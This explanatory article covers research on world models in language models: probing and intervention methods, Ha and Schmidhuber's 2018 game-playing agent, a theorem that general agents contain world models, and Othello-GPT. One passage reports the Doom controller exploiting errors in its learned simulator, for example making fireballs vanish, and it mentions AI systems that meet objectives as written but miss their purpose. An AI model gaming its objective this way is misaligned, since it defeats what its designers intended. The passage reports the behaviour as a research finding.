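# World models in language models: whether they represent past and future states

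## What it would mean for a language model to represent the world

A large language model is a neural network that learns, in the first and longest stage of its training, to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most of that text describes things other than text, such as rooms, journeys, quarrels and games of chess. Researchers ask whether a network that gets good at this prediction also comes to represent the situations the text describes. They usually call such a representation a "world model", and people disagree about world models partly because they mean different things by the term.

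A short story reads, "Mary picks up the ball. She walks to the garden. She puts the ball down." Almost any reader will complete "The ball is now in the" with "garden", although no sentence states where the ball is. The reader relies on the fact that carried things move with whoever carries them. A program could get the same answer without that fact by repeating the last place mentioned. But this method fails if a fourth sentence has Mary go on to the kitchen, because the ball stays in the garden. The question is what a predictor must hold internally to get both versions right, along with a great many others that nobody wrote down in advance.

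The *state* of a situation is the set of facts at one moment that matter for what can happen next. At the end of the three sentences, the ball is in the garden and Mary's hands are free. A *transition* is a change from one state to the next, usually caused by someone's action. A network might infer the present state from the actions in the text and represent it. It might also keep representing earlier states, such as Mary holding the ball while she walked, after she has put it down. Or it might represent future states, such as someone tripping over the ball, before the text mentions them. Each of these needs its own evidence, since a network could represent where the ball is now without representing how it got there.

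### Where a representation could be

A language model reads *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. A series of layers then revises this list. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, attention can add information about the class to the numbers for "it".

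A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. The *residual stream* is the running list of activations at each token, which every layer reads and adds to. A model's weights are set during training and don't change as it processes text, so anything it represents about Mary's ball in particular has to be in the activations, perhaps at the word "ball" or at the last full stop. Because later tokens can draw on earlier ones, a transformer that correctly answers a question about the past may have kept no record of the earlier state. It may instead have computed it from the earlier sentences when it processed the question.

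### Maps, orreries and simulators

As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and can try out actions on it before taking them. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Craik's model represents both the state of the world and how it changes, but a system could represent the state without representing much of how it changes.

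Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, treats being a model as a matter of degree. In a 2024 lecture, *Language Models as World Models*, he ranks models by the questions they allow someone to answer, using the solar system as an example. A printed map shows how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury, but not where the planets will be in three weeks. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can show that and also give the date of the next eclipse. But the actual orbits are built into its gears, so to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, someone would have to take it apart and recompute every orbit, or else run a full simulation of the bodies and the forces between them. A simulator answers the widest range of questions and takes the most work to set up and run.

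In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries. He thought they began to move further up the scale only when they had tools or room to write out intermediate steps. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the scale in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) and includes a level below the map, a look-up table, which stores answers to a fixed list of questions and cannot generalise beyond them. She also points out that the analogy is incomplete because maps and orreries have people to read them. If a network contains something like a map, another part of the same network must read it, and nobody understands well what that part is.

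"World model" can refer to a map, something closer to an orrery, or a simulator. A map would record that Mary's ball is in the garden. Something closer to an orrery would also move the ball whenever whoever is carrying it moves. A simulator could answer what would have happened if the ball had been made of lead. People often support a claim about one of these kinds of world model with evidence for another.

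### A definition that experiments can test

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition for the map end of the scale, after watching heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their criteria concern a network's internals, not its performance. For example, they see no use in calling a program a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts positions perfectly by looking up move sequences in a table. Other researchers, including Keyon Vafa and colleagues, test for world models through behaviour.

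The definition starts from a world W, which can be anything on which one can define a function. An observation function α turns a state of that world into an input in a space X, as a camera does for a room or a writer does for an event. The network is a function f from X to a space of outputs Y. We can split f at an intermediate point, where the space of activations is Z, into f₁, from X to Z, and f₂, from Z to Y. In a transformer, Z includes the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

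The world model, M, is a simplified picture of the world, and there are two routes to it. A person can go directly from the world to M by a modelling function φ, for instance by looking at the garden and noting where the ball lies. Or one can go by way of the text and the network, and read M off the activations with a function g. The network contains the world model M if both routes arrive at the same place:

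φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))), for every state w of the world.

| Symbol | General meaning | In the story of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | the situation that the writer has in mind |
| α | observation | writing the sentences |
| X | input | the tokens of the story |
| f₁ | the network up to the cut | the lower layers |
| Z | internal space | activations at the chosen layer |
| f₂ | the network after the cut | the remaining layers |
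| Y | output | probabilities for the next token |
| M | world model | the ball's location |
| φ | modelling function | a person noting the location |
| g | reading function | a weighted sum that picks out the location |

The equation is too easy to satisfy if g can be any function, because one could apply g to the activations and call whatever comes out a picture of the world. Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ to belong to classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. For g, the common choice is a linear function, essentially a weighted sum. For φ, there is often no mathematical description of the world to work from, so they settle for functions that a person can understand and describe, a class they concede is vague. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately, and do not specify how close the approximation must be. A network that roughly satisfies it may combine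 a partial world model with rules of thumb.

Further conditions exclude cases that meet the definition trivially. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could have read it straight from the input. For example, simple linear operations on counts of how often words occur near one another in a large body of text can recover a rough relation between countries and their capitals, or between male and female terms. A network given those counts as input would contain a model of geography that it had not learned. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, makes this a practical concern for language models. Others had decoded four properties (place, time, pain and emotion) from the models' activations. Barenholtz decoded much of the same information from static word embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every context.

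Li and colleagues give a less obvious example from dynamics. Suppose a system has n variables and an observer records only one number at each moment. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings together contain a faithful image of the whole system. A network trained to predict the next reading might then appear to have discovered hidden variables that were already in its input.

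A world model is *emergent*, in their usage, if no simple function can compute it from the output either. The term does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training. When the task is to name the ball's location, we should expect to find the location inside the network just before the answer. The words "The ball is now in the" are therefore a poor place to look for an emergent world model, because the next token largely gives the location. The full stop after "She puts the ball down" is a better place.

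To be *causal*, the world model M must affect what the network does next. In the strictest version, M alone determines the output, which Li and colleagues expect only in small artificial tasks. In the weaker version, M needs to determine only some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one, although the neuron alone could not determine the next character.

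Finally, a world model may be *local*, working only for some states of the world or some kinds of text. Li and colleagues speculate that general-purpose systems can have only local world models.

They leave the effects of actions for later work. A network could pass all these tests on the ball's location in every sentence, but the definition would not cover how the ball got from one location to the next. Conversely, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built networks called "world models" in 2018 to predict what follows an action, and these need not contain a world model in this sense.

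### Probes and interventions

In experiments, the reading function g corresponds to a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For the ball, a researcher would run a language model on thousands of stories like Mary's, store the activations at a chosen layer and token, and train the probe to predict the ball's location from those activations alone. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe succeeds on stories it was not trained on, the activations carry information about where the ball is.

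A model's activations may carry information about the state a story describes in a form that leaves the probe to do most of the inference. Andreas therefore insists on a very simple probe, a single matrix in his own experiments, because a deep network might learn to interpret the story by itself. Mitchell describes how that could happen in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025). If the activations held only a compressed copy of the input, a powerful enough probe could unpack the copy, work out the state and score very well, so its score would not show that the model had worked out the state.

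A decoder can recover the state of a world from a language model's activations even if the language model did not compute that state. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) demonstrates this with a control experiment. Its decoder has a hand-written rule for combining events across sentences. From the middle-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, the decoder recovered the state of short synthetic stories with 98.1% accuracy. It reached 98.5% from the input embeddings of each sentence, which no layer of the language model had processed, so it did not need the language model's own processing to recover the state.

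Comparing a probe on the activations with one on the raw input is the most direct way to check whether the probe is computing the state itself. Another check, which Li and colleagues take from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, replaces the network's lower layers with a random function. This function scrambles the input without computing anything useful, so a probe that still finds the state must be computing it on its own. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Andreas acknowledges that researchers may sort facts into categories that differ from the network's own and so miss information that is there.

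Testing whether the network also uses the information requires an *intervention*, a deliberate edit of the activations while the network runs. For example, a researcher could edit the activations so that the probe's output changes from "garden" to "kitchen", then check whether the model's continuation changes to match. If it does, the continuation depends on something that the edit altered. If it does not, the network may still use the information, because layers all along the residual stream can read it and write it again. Li and colleagues note that an effective edit may have to change several layers together.

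Two papers from 2026 give an example of information that a model represents but does not use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori and colleagues call a representation "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the response and "inert" if one can decode it but the model does not use it. They found that the representations models build from material in the prompt are largely inert. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues extended the same task. They assigned the names of fruits to the points of a small grid and gave the model a walk across it, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits, each a neighbour of the one before. The model then saw some pairs such as "lime" and "fig", where "fig" lies two steps to the right of "lime", and had to complete a new pair.

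A linear probe could recover from the activations which fruits were neighbours, about equally well whether or not the prompt began with worked examples from other grids. The model's answers, however, improved with more examples. To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues erased the few dimensions, out of 2,560 or more, in which the probe had found the grid. As a control, they erased the same number of random dimensions, because almost any damage to a network will worsen its answers. Erasing the grid did more harm than erasing random dimensions, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The examples had made the model use a map that it was building anyway. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that random dimensions are a weak comparison, since erasing other information relevant to the task might have done as much harm. The grid they decoded is also a map in Andreas's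 sense, a layout that does not change as the walk proceeds.

### Correspondence and use

Philosophers had reached similar conditions through a different argument. In one family of theories, something inside a system represents something outside it partly because their structures match, meaning that internal states can be paired with external things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. But such matches are everywhere. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that a correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. For example, if the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and the order of their colours happened to mirror some order among nearby objects, the colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

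Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this to language models and splits "use" into two requirements. The network's processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, which interventions test, and the network's success must depend on how well that structure matches what it supposedly represents. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's neurons might even respond to the distances in its brain, but the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

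The second requirement is harder to meet for systems trained only on text. Word statistics mirror the world to some degree, so a structure that seems to match geography may instead match how people write about geography, and the network may benefit only from that match. To distinguish these possibilities, Williams proposes adjusting a layer's activations to fit the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the word statistics, and comparing which change improves performance more. The real relation and the word statistics do differ, since "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

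How a model was trained determines what counts as improvement. Training on next tokens rewards probable continuations, and if Poland moved its capital to Kraków without anyone writing about it, "Warsaw" would still be the probable continuation. Later training on human judgements of helpfulness and honesty rewards answers for being right. Williams concludes that text-trained models may well represent the real world, but that nobody has yet shown that they do.

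This difficulty matters less for the story of Mary's ball. The only facts about the garden are those the text states or implies, so the text can't be wrong about them. The rival explanation here is that the model uses a shortcut, such as repeating the last place named, and adding a fourth sentence to the story can test for that.

Millière and Buckner add that a real representation can be wrong, and they suggest how to look for such errors. In their example, a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations at that point, and correcting only that reading makes the model use a singular verb, there is some reason to say that the model misrepresented the subject. The same procedure would work if a model got a ball's location wrong.

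### The opposed positions

Li and colleagues cite Emily Bender and co-authors (2021) and Yann LeCun (2022) for the view that networks superficially mimic their training data. Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment that Williams retells. An octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistics of the signals and eventually takes one correspondent's place. It can send plausible replies about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal with the fruit. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LeCun holds that models that generate text token by token lack world models in principle, and he has proposed a different architecture. Mitchell also cites Subbarao Kambhampati, who attributes the models' success to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of training text.

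On the other side, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that text "is actually a projection of the world", so a network that learns to predict text learns more and more about the world. In *Does AI Understand the World*, Andrew Ng cites a network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello, which turned out to represent the position on the board. He generalizes from this result and has little doubt that models trained on human text build world models too. That is a large generalization, because Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a network trained on nothing else benefits from keeping track of them.

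Some sceptical arguments also draw their conclusions too quickly. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. This inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out the later stages of training. Finding out whether a model represents the world therefore requires studying trained networks case by case.

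In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, a broader claim than that it has a world model. In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. She accepted that some small networks hold a usable record of a game's state, but saw signs that they arrive at it through what one group of researchers called a "bag of heuristics", a large number of narrow rules that mostly agree. On familiar inputs, these rules can be nearly impossible to distinguish from a compact model. She expects them to fail on inputs sufficiently unlike the training data, or *out of distribution*, such as a ten-by-ten Othello board.

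## The world models of Ha and Schmidhuber, built to predict

Researchers have to look for a world model in a language model after training, because nobody builds one in. In an older line of work, engineers build the world model as a separate part, so they know where it is. The best-known example is the system in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which was trained to play two simple video games. One of its networks only predicts what the game will show next. Here, "world model" means a model of how a situation changes, in which engineers know which parts represent the past, the present and the future.

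The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximize reward. Large networks are hard to train on reward because one total score after a thousand frames of play gives little indication of which actions helped. Ha and Schmidhuber therefore trained most of the agent on prediction, where every frame supplies a correct answer, and only a tiny part on reward.

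### Three parts

V (for vision) compresses each frame from 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel) to a vector z_t of 32 numbers in the first game and 64 in the second. It is a variational autoencoder. One half of the network compresses the frame, the other half rebuilds it, and training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt frame. Since z_t describes a single frame, it can show where a fireball is but generally not which way it is moving.

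M, for memory, is a recurrent network. It processes its input one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state h_t, from each step to the next. From z_t, h_t and the agent's action a_t, it computes a probability distribution over the next frame's vector:

P(z_{t+1} | a_t, z_t, h_t)

M outputs a distribution because the same situation in a game can lead to different next frames. A monster may fire or not, and averaging the two outcomes would give a frame that never occurs. The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, and drawing a sample from it gives one definite next frame. The temperature setting, τ, controls how random the samples are.

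C, for controller, chooses the action with a linear function:

a_t = W_c [z_t h_t] + b_c

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, W_c is a table of weights, and b_c is a list of constants. In the first game, z_t has 32 numbers, h_t has 256, and there are three actions, so C has (32 + 256) × 3 + 3 = 867 adjustable numbers, or parameters. V has 4,348,547 parameters and M has 422,368.

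Information about the agent's past is held in M's hidden state, h_t. M has no access to earlier frames, so it can use only what h_t has retained from them. The future is represented in M's output, the distribution over z_{t+1}. M computes this prediction partly from h_t, so training shapes h_t to retain whatever improves the prediction. Training does not favour retaining a past event that makes no difference to later frames.

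### Driving with and without M

In the first game, a car race seen from above, the agent earns reward for covering as many tiles of a random track as it can in the least time. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs with random actions, trained V on the frames, and then trained M on the sequences of compressed frames and actions. Neither network's training used the reward. An evolutionary algorithm found the weights of C. In each generation, it tested 64 variants of the controller on 16 drives each and drew the next generation from near the better ones.

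The game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 consecutive trials. A controller that received only z_t scored 632 ± 251, and its car wobbled and missed sharp corners. With both z_t and h_t, the controller scored 906 ± 21. To test whether the gain came from having more parameters, Ha and Schmidhuber added a layer to the controller without M, which brought it to 1,443 parameters and a score of 788 ± 141.

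So h_t helped a great deal. It is harder to say whether prediction itself helped, because h_t also carries information about how the car has been moving, and that alone might steady the steering. The agent also does not plan. C responds directly to h_t, and the agent never runs M forward during a race to compare possible actions.

### Learning to play inside the predictions

In the second experiment, M replaced the game. The game was a scenario from the shooter Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent dodges left or right. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber trained M to predict both the next frame's vector and whether the agent would die in that frame. With these two predictions, M could simulate the game. Given an action, it predicted whether the game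 was over and sampled the next vector, which became its next input. They evolved C entirely in this simulation and only afterwards tested it in Doom.

From recordings of random play, M had learned to move several fireballs along their paths, to stop the agent at the walls and to end the game after a hit. It did not keep the number of monsters right. How well C's skill carried over depended heavily on the temperature:

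| Temperature τ | Score inside M | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller C scored almost perfectly inside the model M but slightly worse than random actions in the real game. At that temperature, M's samples never switch to the branch in which a monster fires, whatever the agent does, so C learned to survive in a room without fireballs.

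In early experiments, C also exploited M's errors. In some runs it moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing, and when a fireball began to form, it could move so as to make the fireball vanish. M is reliable only for situations like those in its training data. Evolution selects only for score, so it favours controllers that steer into situations where M's errors help them. C had an unusual advantage because it received M's memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal states of the game engine.

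Many learning systems find loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including several that met an objective as written but missed its purpose. In Doom, the loophole was in the learned world model rather than the objective, since the designers did want the agent to survive.

A higher temperature makes such tricks less dependable, but one that is too high makes the game too random to learn from. The scores inside M were highest at 0.10, so it took trials in the real game to find the best setting, 1.15.

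V reproduced the irrelevant brick patterns on Doom's side walls but lost the racetrack tiles that the agent is rewarded for reaching. Training a network to reconstruct or predict what it sees gives it no information about which parts of the scene are important.

### From 1990 to the learned simulators of 2026

The 2018 system is a simplified version of much older designs. Schmidhuber (2020) recounts in *Deep Learning* that in 1990 he paired a recurrent controller with a recurrent world model that learned to predict the consequences of the controller's actions. Unlike the 2018 agent, the 1990 system planned. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the two networks ran together for a fixed number of steps without acting, while the world model predicted a "pain" signal. The system then calculated how small changes would reduce the predicted pain, and made those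 changes.

Schmidhuber also rewarded the controller for actions whose results M predicted badly, which drew the agent towards things M had not yet learned. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing white noise, which is unpredictable, so in 1991 he rewarded improvement in M's predictions instead.

*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists similar network world models going back to Paul Werbos in 1981, and cites a 1989 system that learned to back up a model truck. Thrun's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990) uses one network to propose a plan, then improves the plan by passing it through a chain of learned world models.

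Later systems mostly kept the idea of compressing observations and predicting in the compressed space. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) traces this idea through PlaNet and Dreamer, which still learn to rebuild what they observe, to the designs LeCun favours, which predict the next compressed representation without rebuilding the observation. Without rebuilding, the encoder can give every frame the same vector, which makes prediction perfect but useless. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, prevents this by forcing the vectors to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. A robot can use such a model to compare sequences of actions, then carry out the first action of the best sequence, look again and replan, which limits the damage from errors like M's. Other recent systems generate full images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a text prompt into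 a scene that a person can explore in real time, and the robotaxi company Waymo adapted it in February 2026 to simulate driving.

### How a language model differs

Engineers chose which network in these agents would be the world model, so its location is known, as Li and colleagues remark. A language model uses the same layers for grammar, style, facts and any representation of the situation, so researchers have to use probes to search those layers for that representation.

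However, knowing which part of the agent is the predictive network does not reveal what that network represents, and such a network need not contain a world model as Li and colleagues define it. To find one in the Doom agent, someone would have to train a probe to read, say, the position of each fireball from z_t and M's memory. C is also a linear function of those vectors, but it outputs an action. Its success shows that good actions are easy to compute from the vectors, but it does not show whether the fireballs' positions are.

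M and a language model also predict different things. Each of M's predictions covers a whole frame, so an error about any visible object can increase its training loss. A language model predicts one token, and many tokens depend very little on the state of the world. For example, after "Mary picks up", the word "the" is likely wherever she is standing. Text therefore trains a model on the state less consistently than frames do, but it also covers more, because it describes motives and distant events that no frame shows.

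Zhu argues that next-token prediction can nevertheless teach a model about dynamics, because different passages make it predict different things. To continue "Mary let go of the ball, and it", the model must predict the consequence of an act. To continue "The ball was on the floor because Mary had", it must predict the act that explains a consequence. If a text states Mary's aim and breaks off before she does anything, the model must choose an action, as C does in the Doom agent. These examples show that text contains the information needed to learn dynamics, but not how much of it a given model has learned or in what form.

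M receives the action as a separate input, so an experimenter can hold z_t and h_t fixed, change the action from left to right and compare the two predictions. In a story, the action is part of the text. Changing "She walks to the garden" to "She walks to the kitchen" changes the action, but may also change what kind of story this seems to be. If Mary's action is not yet in the text, the model's prediction combines a guess about what she will do with a guess about the result. Zhu similarly notes that video models that do not receive the action average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning. In some later experiments, researchers therefore give language models an explicit action and ask for the next state.

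M can run without the game, using its own predictions as input. A language model can also run on its own output, and its text may describe a sequence of events, but it has no separate part that predicts the next state of the scene rather than the next words about it. M also has a fixed-size memory and cannot recover information lost from it, whereas a transformer can return to earlier tokens as long as they are still in its input.

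The racing agent used M as a source of information, and the Doom agent trained inside it. Neither planned by comparing imagined futures while playing, although M would have made this possible. A language model writes one token at a time, with no step that compares possible continuations, so any looking ahead would have to happen inside the network and be learned in training.

### Predictive models that nobody trained to predict

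Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, tested a case between predictive models that engineers build and those that emerge without being designed. At each step, their agent saw the real environment with probability p. Otherwise it saw the output of an internal network, which produced a new observation from the previous observation and the action. The agent could not tell which it was getting. They trained both the internal network and the part that chose actions on reward alone, and never scored the internal network on whether its output matched reality.

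The internal network learned to predict anyway, to some extent. In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it, and it managed this even when it saw only a tenth of the frames. Freeman and colleagues then trained new agents entirely inside some of the internal networks, and some of these agents could swing up the pole in the original task and balance it for a while. When the original agent had seen most of the frames, its internal network did not become a usable model, because the task did not require one.

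The models that did appear were uneven. One balanced the pole at a slant. In a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires, a typical model predicted well what would happen after a move down or to the right and badly after other moves, which was enough for the agent to do the task adequately. In the car race, the model tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in sight. Training for reward had produced the parts of a world model that the task needed but not others. The designers had also contributed to the prediction by supplying a network with the right inputs and outputs and a way to use its predictions.

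Freeman and colleagues also show that a controller can succeed at a single task even when the world model behind it is almost entirely wrong. For the easier problem of keeping an upright pole balanced, they chose equations of motion at random, worked out a controller for a pole that obeyed them, and applied it to the real pole. This worked for a wide range of random equations.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this cannot hold for an agent that succeeds at enough different tasks. Their world model gives, for each state s and action a, the probability P that the next state is s′. They show that one can approximate these probabilities, as P̂, from the agent's choices of action alone when it is given various goals.

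The proof infers probabilities from an agent's bets. Suppose we want to know how often pushing a sticky door opens it. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these, and a competent agent picks the likelier one. We repeat this with other values of k and note where its choice switches. If it switches at about 30, the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

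The theorem says how accurate the result must be. Let n be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and sequences of 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and at most about 0.14 for one that achieves half the best possible success rate. This limit falls as the sequences get longer, so even a rather unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

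The assumptions are strong. The environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities never change. The agent observes the full state, does not randomise, and meets the success condition on every goal up to the given length, although the proof needs only a small subset of those goals. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues could still recover the probabilities with low average error from trained agents that failed completely on some goals.

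They also prove that the result fails for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be optimal while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent only partly observes.

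A language model trained only to predict text does not pursue goals in an environment, so the theorem does not cover it directly. One that works as an agent might meet the conditions in some narrow domain, and the transition probabilities there could then be worked out from its choices. This would be evidence about transitions but not about memory, because in the original theorem the current state contains everything that matters for the future, so the agent has no need to represent the past. Nor would it show where in the network the information lies, or whether a simple probe could find it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

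## Board games: reading a position from a list of moves

A list of moves in a board game records each action, such as placing a disc on square E3, but not the resulting position. The moves so far fully determine the position, and the position determines which moves are legal next. A network given only move lists can therefore predict the next move better if it computes the position. Researchers can calculate the true position after every move to check whether the network has done so.

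*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess because ordinary text rarely lets researchers check whether a model tracks the state of what it describes. If the notation gives a piece's starting square before its destination, an experimenter can supply the starting square and see whether the model names a destination that the piece there could move to. This tests whether the model is tracking the board, and it requires only the model's output.

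Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define a game of this kind by a starting board B₀, a rule V that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule U that gives the board after a move. After move m_t,

B_t = U(m_t, B_{t−1}), and the legal next moves are V(B_t).

B_t is the state of the board after move t, and U is the transition from one state to the next. The network receives only the moves m₁ to m_t and learns to predict m_{t+1}. Here, "world model" means a representation of B_t, and whether the network has also learned something like U is a separate question.

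### A short opening

Othello is played on a board with eight columns, A to H, and eight rows, 1 to 8. It begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on E4 and D5. Black and White take turns, and Black goes first. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and all the trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn.

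Suppose a game begins E3, D3, C5. Black's disc on E3 traps the white disc on E4, which turns black. White's disc on D3 traps the black disc on D4, which turns white. Black's disc on C5 then traps the discs on D5 and D4, which both turn black. The disc on D4 has changed colour twice, although D4 isn't in the list of moves. A record of which squares have been played would show which squares are occupied, but not the colour of the disc on each.

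### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four. Each token starts as a random list of 512 numbers, so nothing in the input indicates that B4 and C4 are neighbours, or that there is a board.

One version of the network was trained on most of a collection of about 140,000 games between human players, mainly from championships, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. In unseen games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version, 0.01% for the random-game version, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

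Memorisation could in principle produce such a result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 a machine that seems intelligent because it looks up its answers in an enormous table. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, from the random training games. The network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%, although a quarter of the possible games were missing.

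They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at one layer. The linear probes did poorly. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine their inputs in more complicated ways, did much better. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
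| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Mitchell raises the possibility that the nonlinear probe itself computed the board. The first row is some evidence against this, because the extra layer hardly helped when the probe had only an untrained network's scrambled version of the moves. But this evidence is not conclusive, because training could have put the moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use without producing a representation of the board.

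### Flipping a disc inside the network

The interventions gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took a partial game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations at the last move in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc on that square. They did this at every layer from the fourth to the last, without changing the list of moves.

After E3, D3 in the opening above, for example, Black can play on any square from C2 to C6. If the disc on D3 were black instead of white, C2 would be illegal and D6 would become legal. If a network uses its internal board, flipping D3 on that board should make it stop predicting C2 and start predicting D6. No legal game contains this edited position, because it has four black discs and two white ones, and every legal game has three of each after two moves.

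Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in play and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. For each edit, they compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Without the edit, the network averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

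None of the network's training games led to the unreachable boards, so it could not have memorised which moves to predict there. It must compute legal moves from an encoding of the individual squares, which the edit can change one square at a time. The evidence for a causal world model in this small network is therefore good.

### Mine and yours

If the network represents the board, it is odd that a linear probe cannot read it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the fault lay in the labels. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. Here are two squares from the short opening under both descriptions:

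| Moves so far | Next to move | D4 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | black, mine | white, yours |
| E3 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| E3, D3 | Black | white, yours | black, mine |
| E3, D3, C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |

E4 stays black after the first move but alternates between "yours" and "mine". D4 changes colour on the second and third moves but remains "yours", because the player making each move captures it.

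To convert ownership to colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A weighted sum cannot compute this, because it cannot count "mine" towards black on one turn and towards white on the next. A probe with a hidden layer can treat the two cases separately. The nonlinear probes had therefore been computing something themselves, but only the conversion from ownership to colour.

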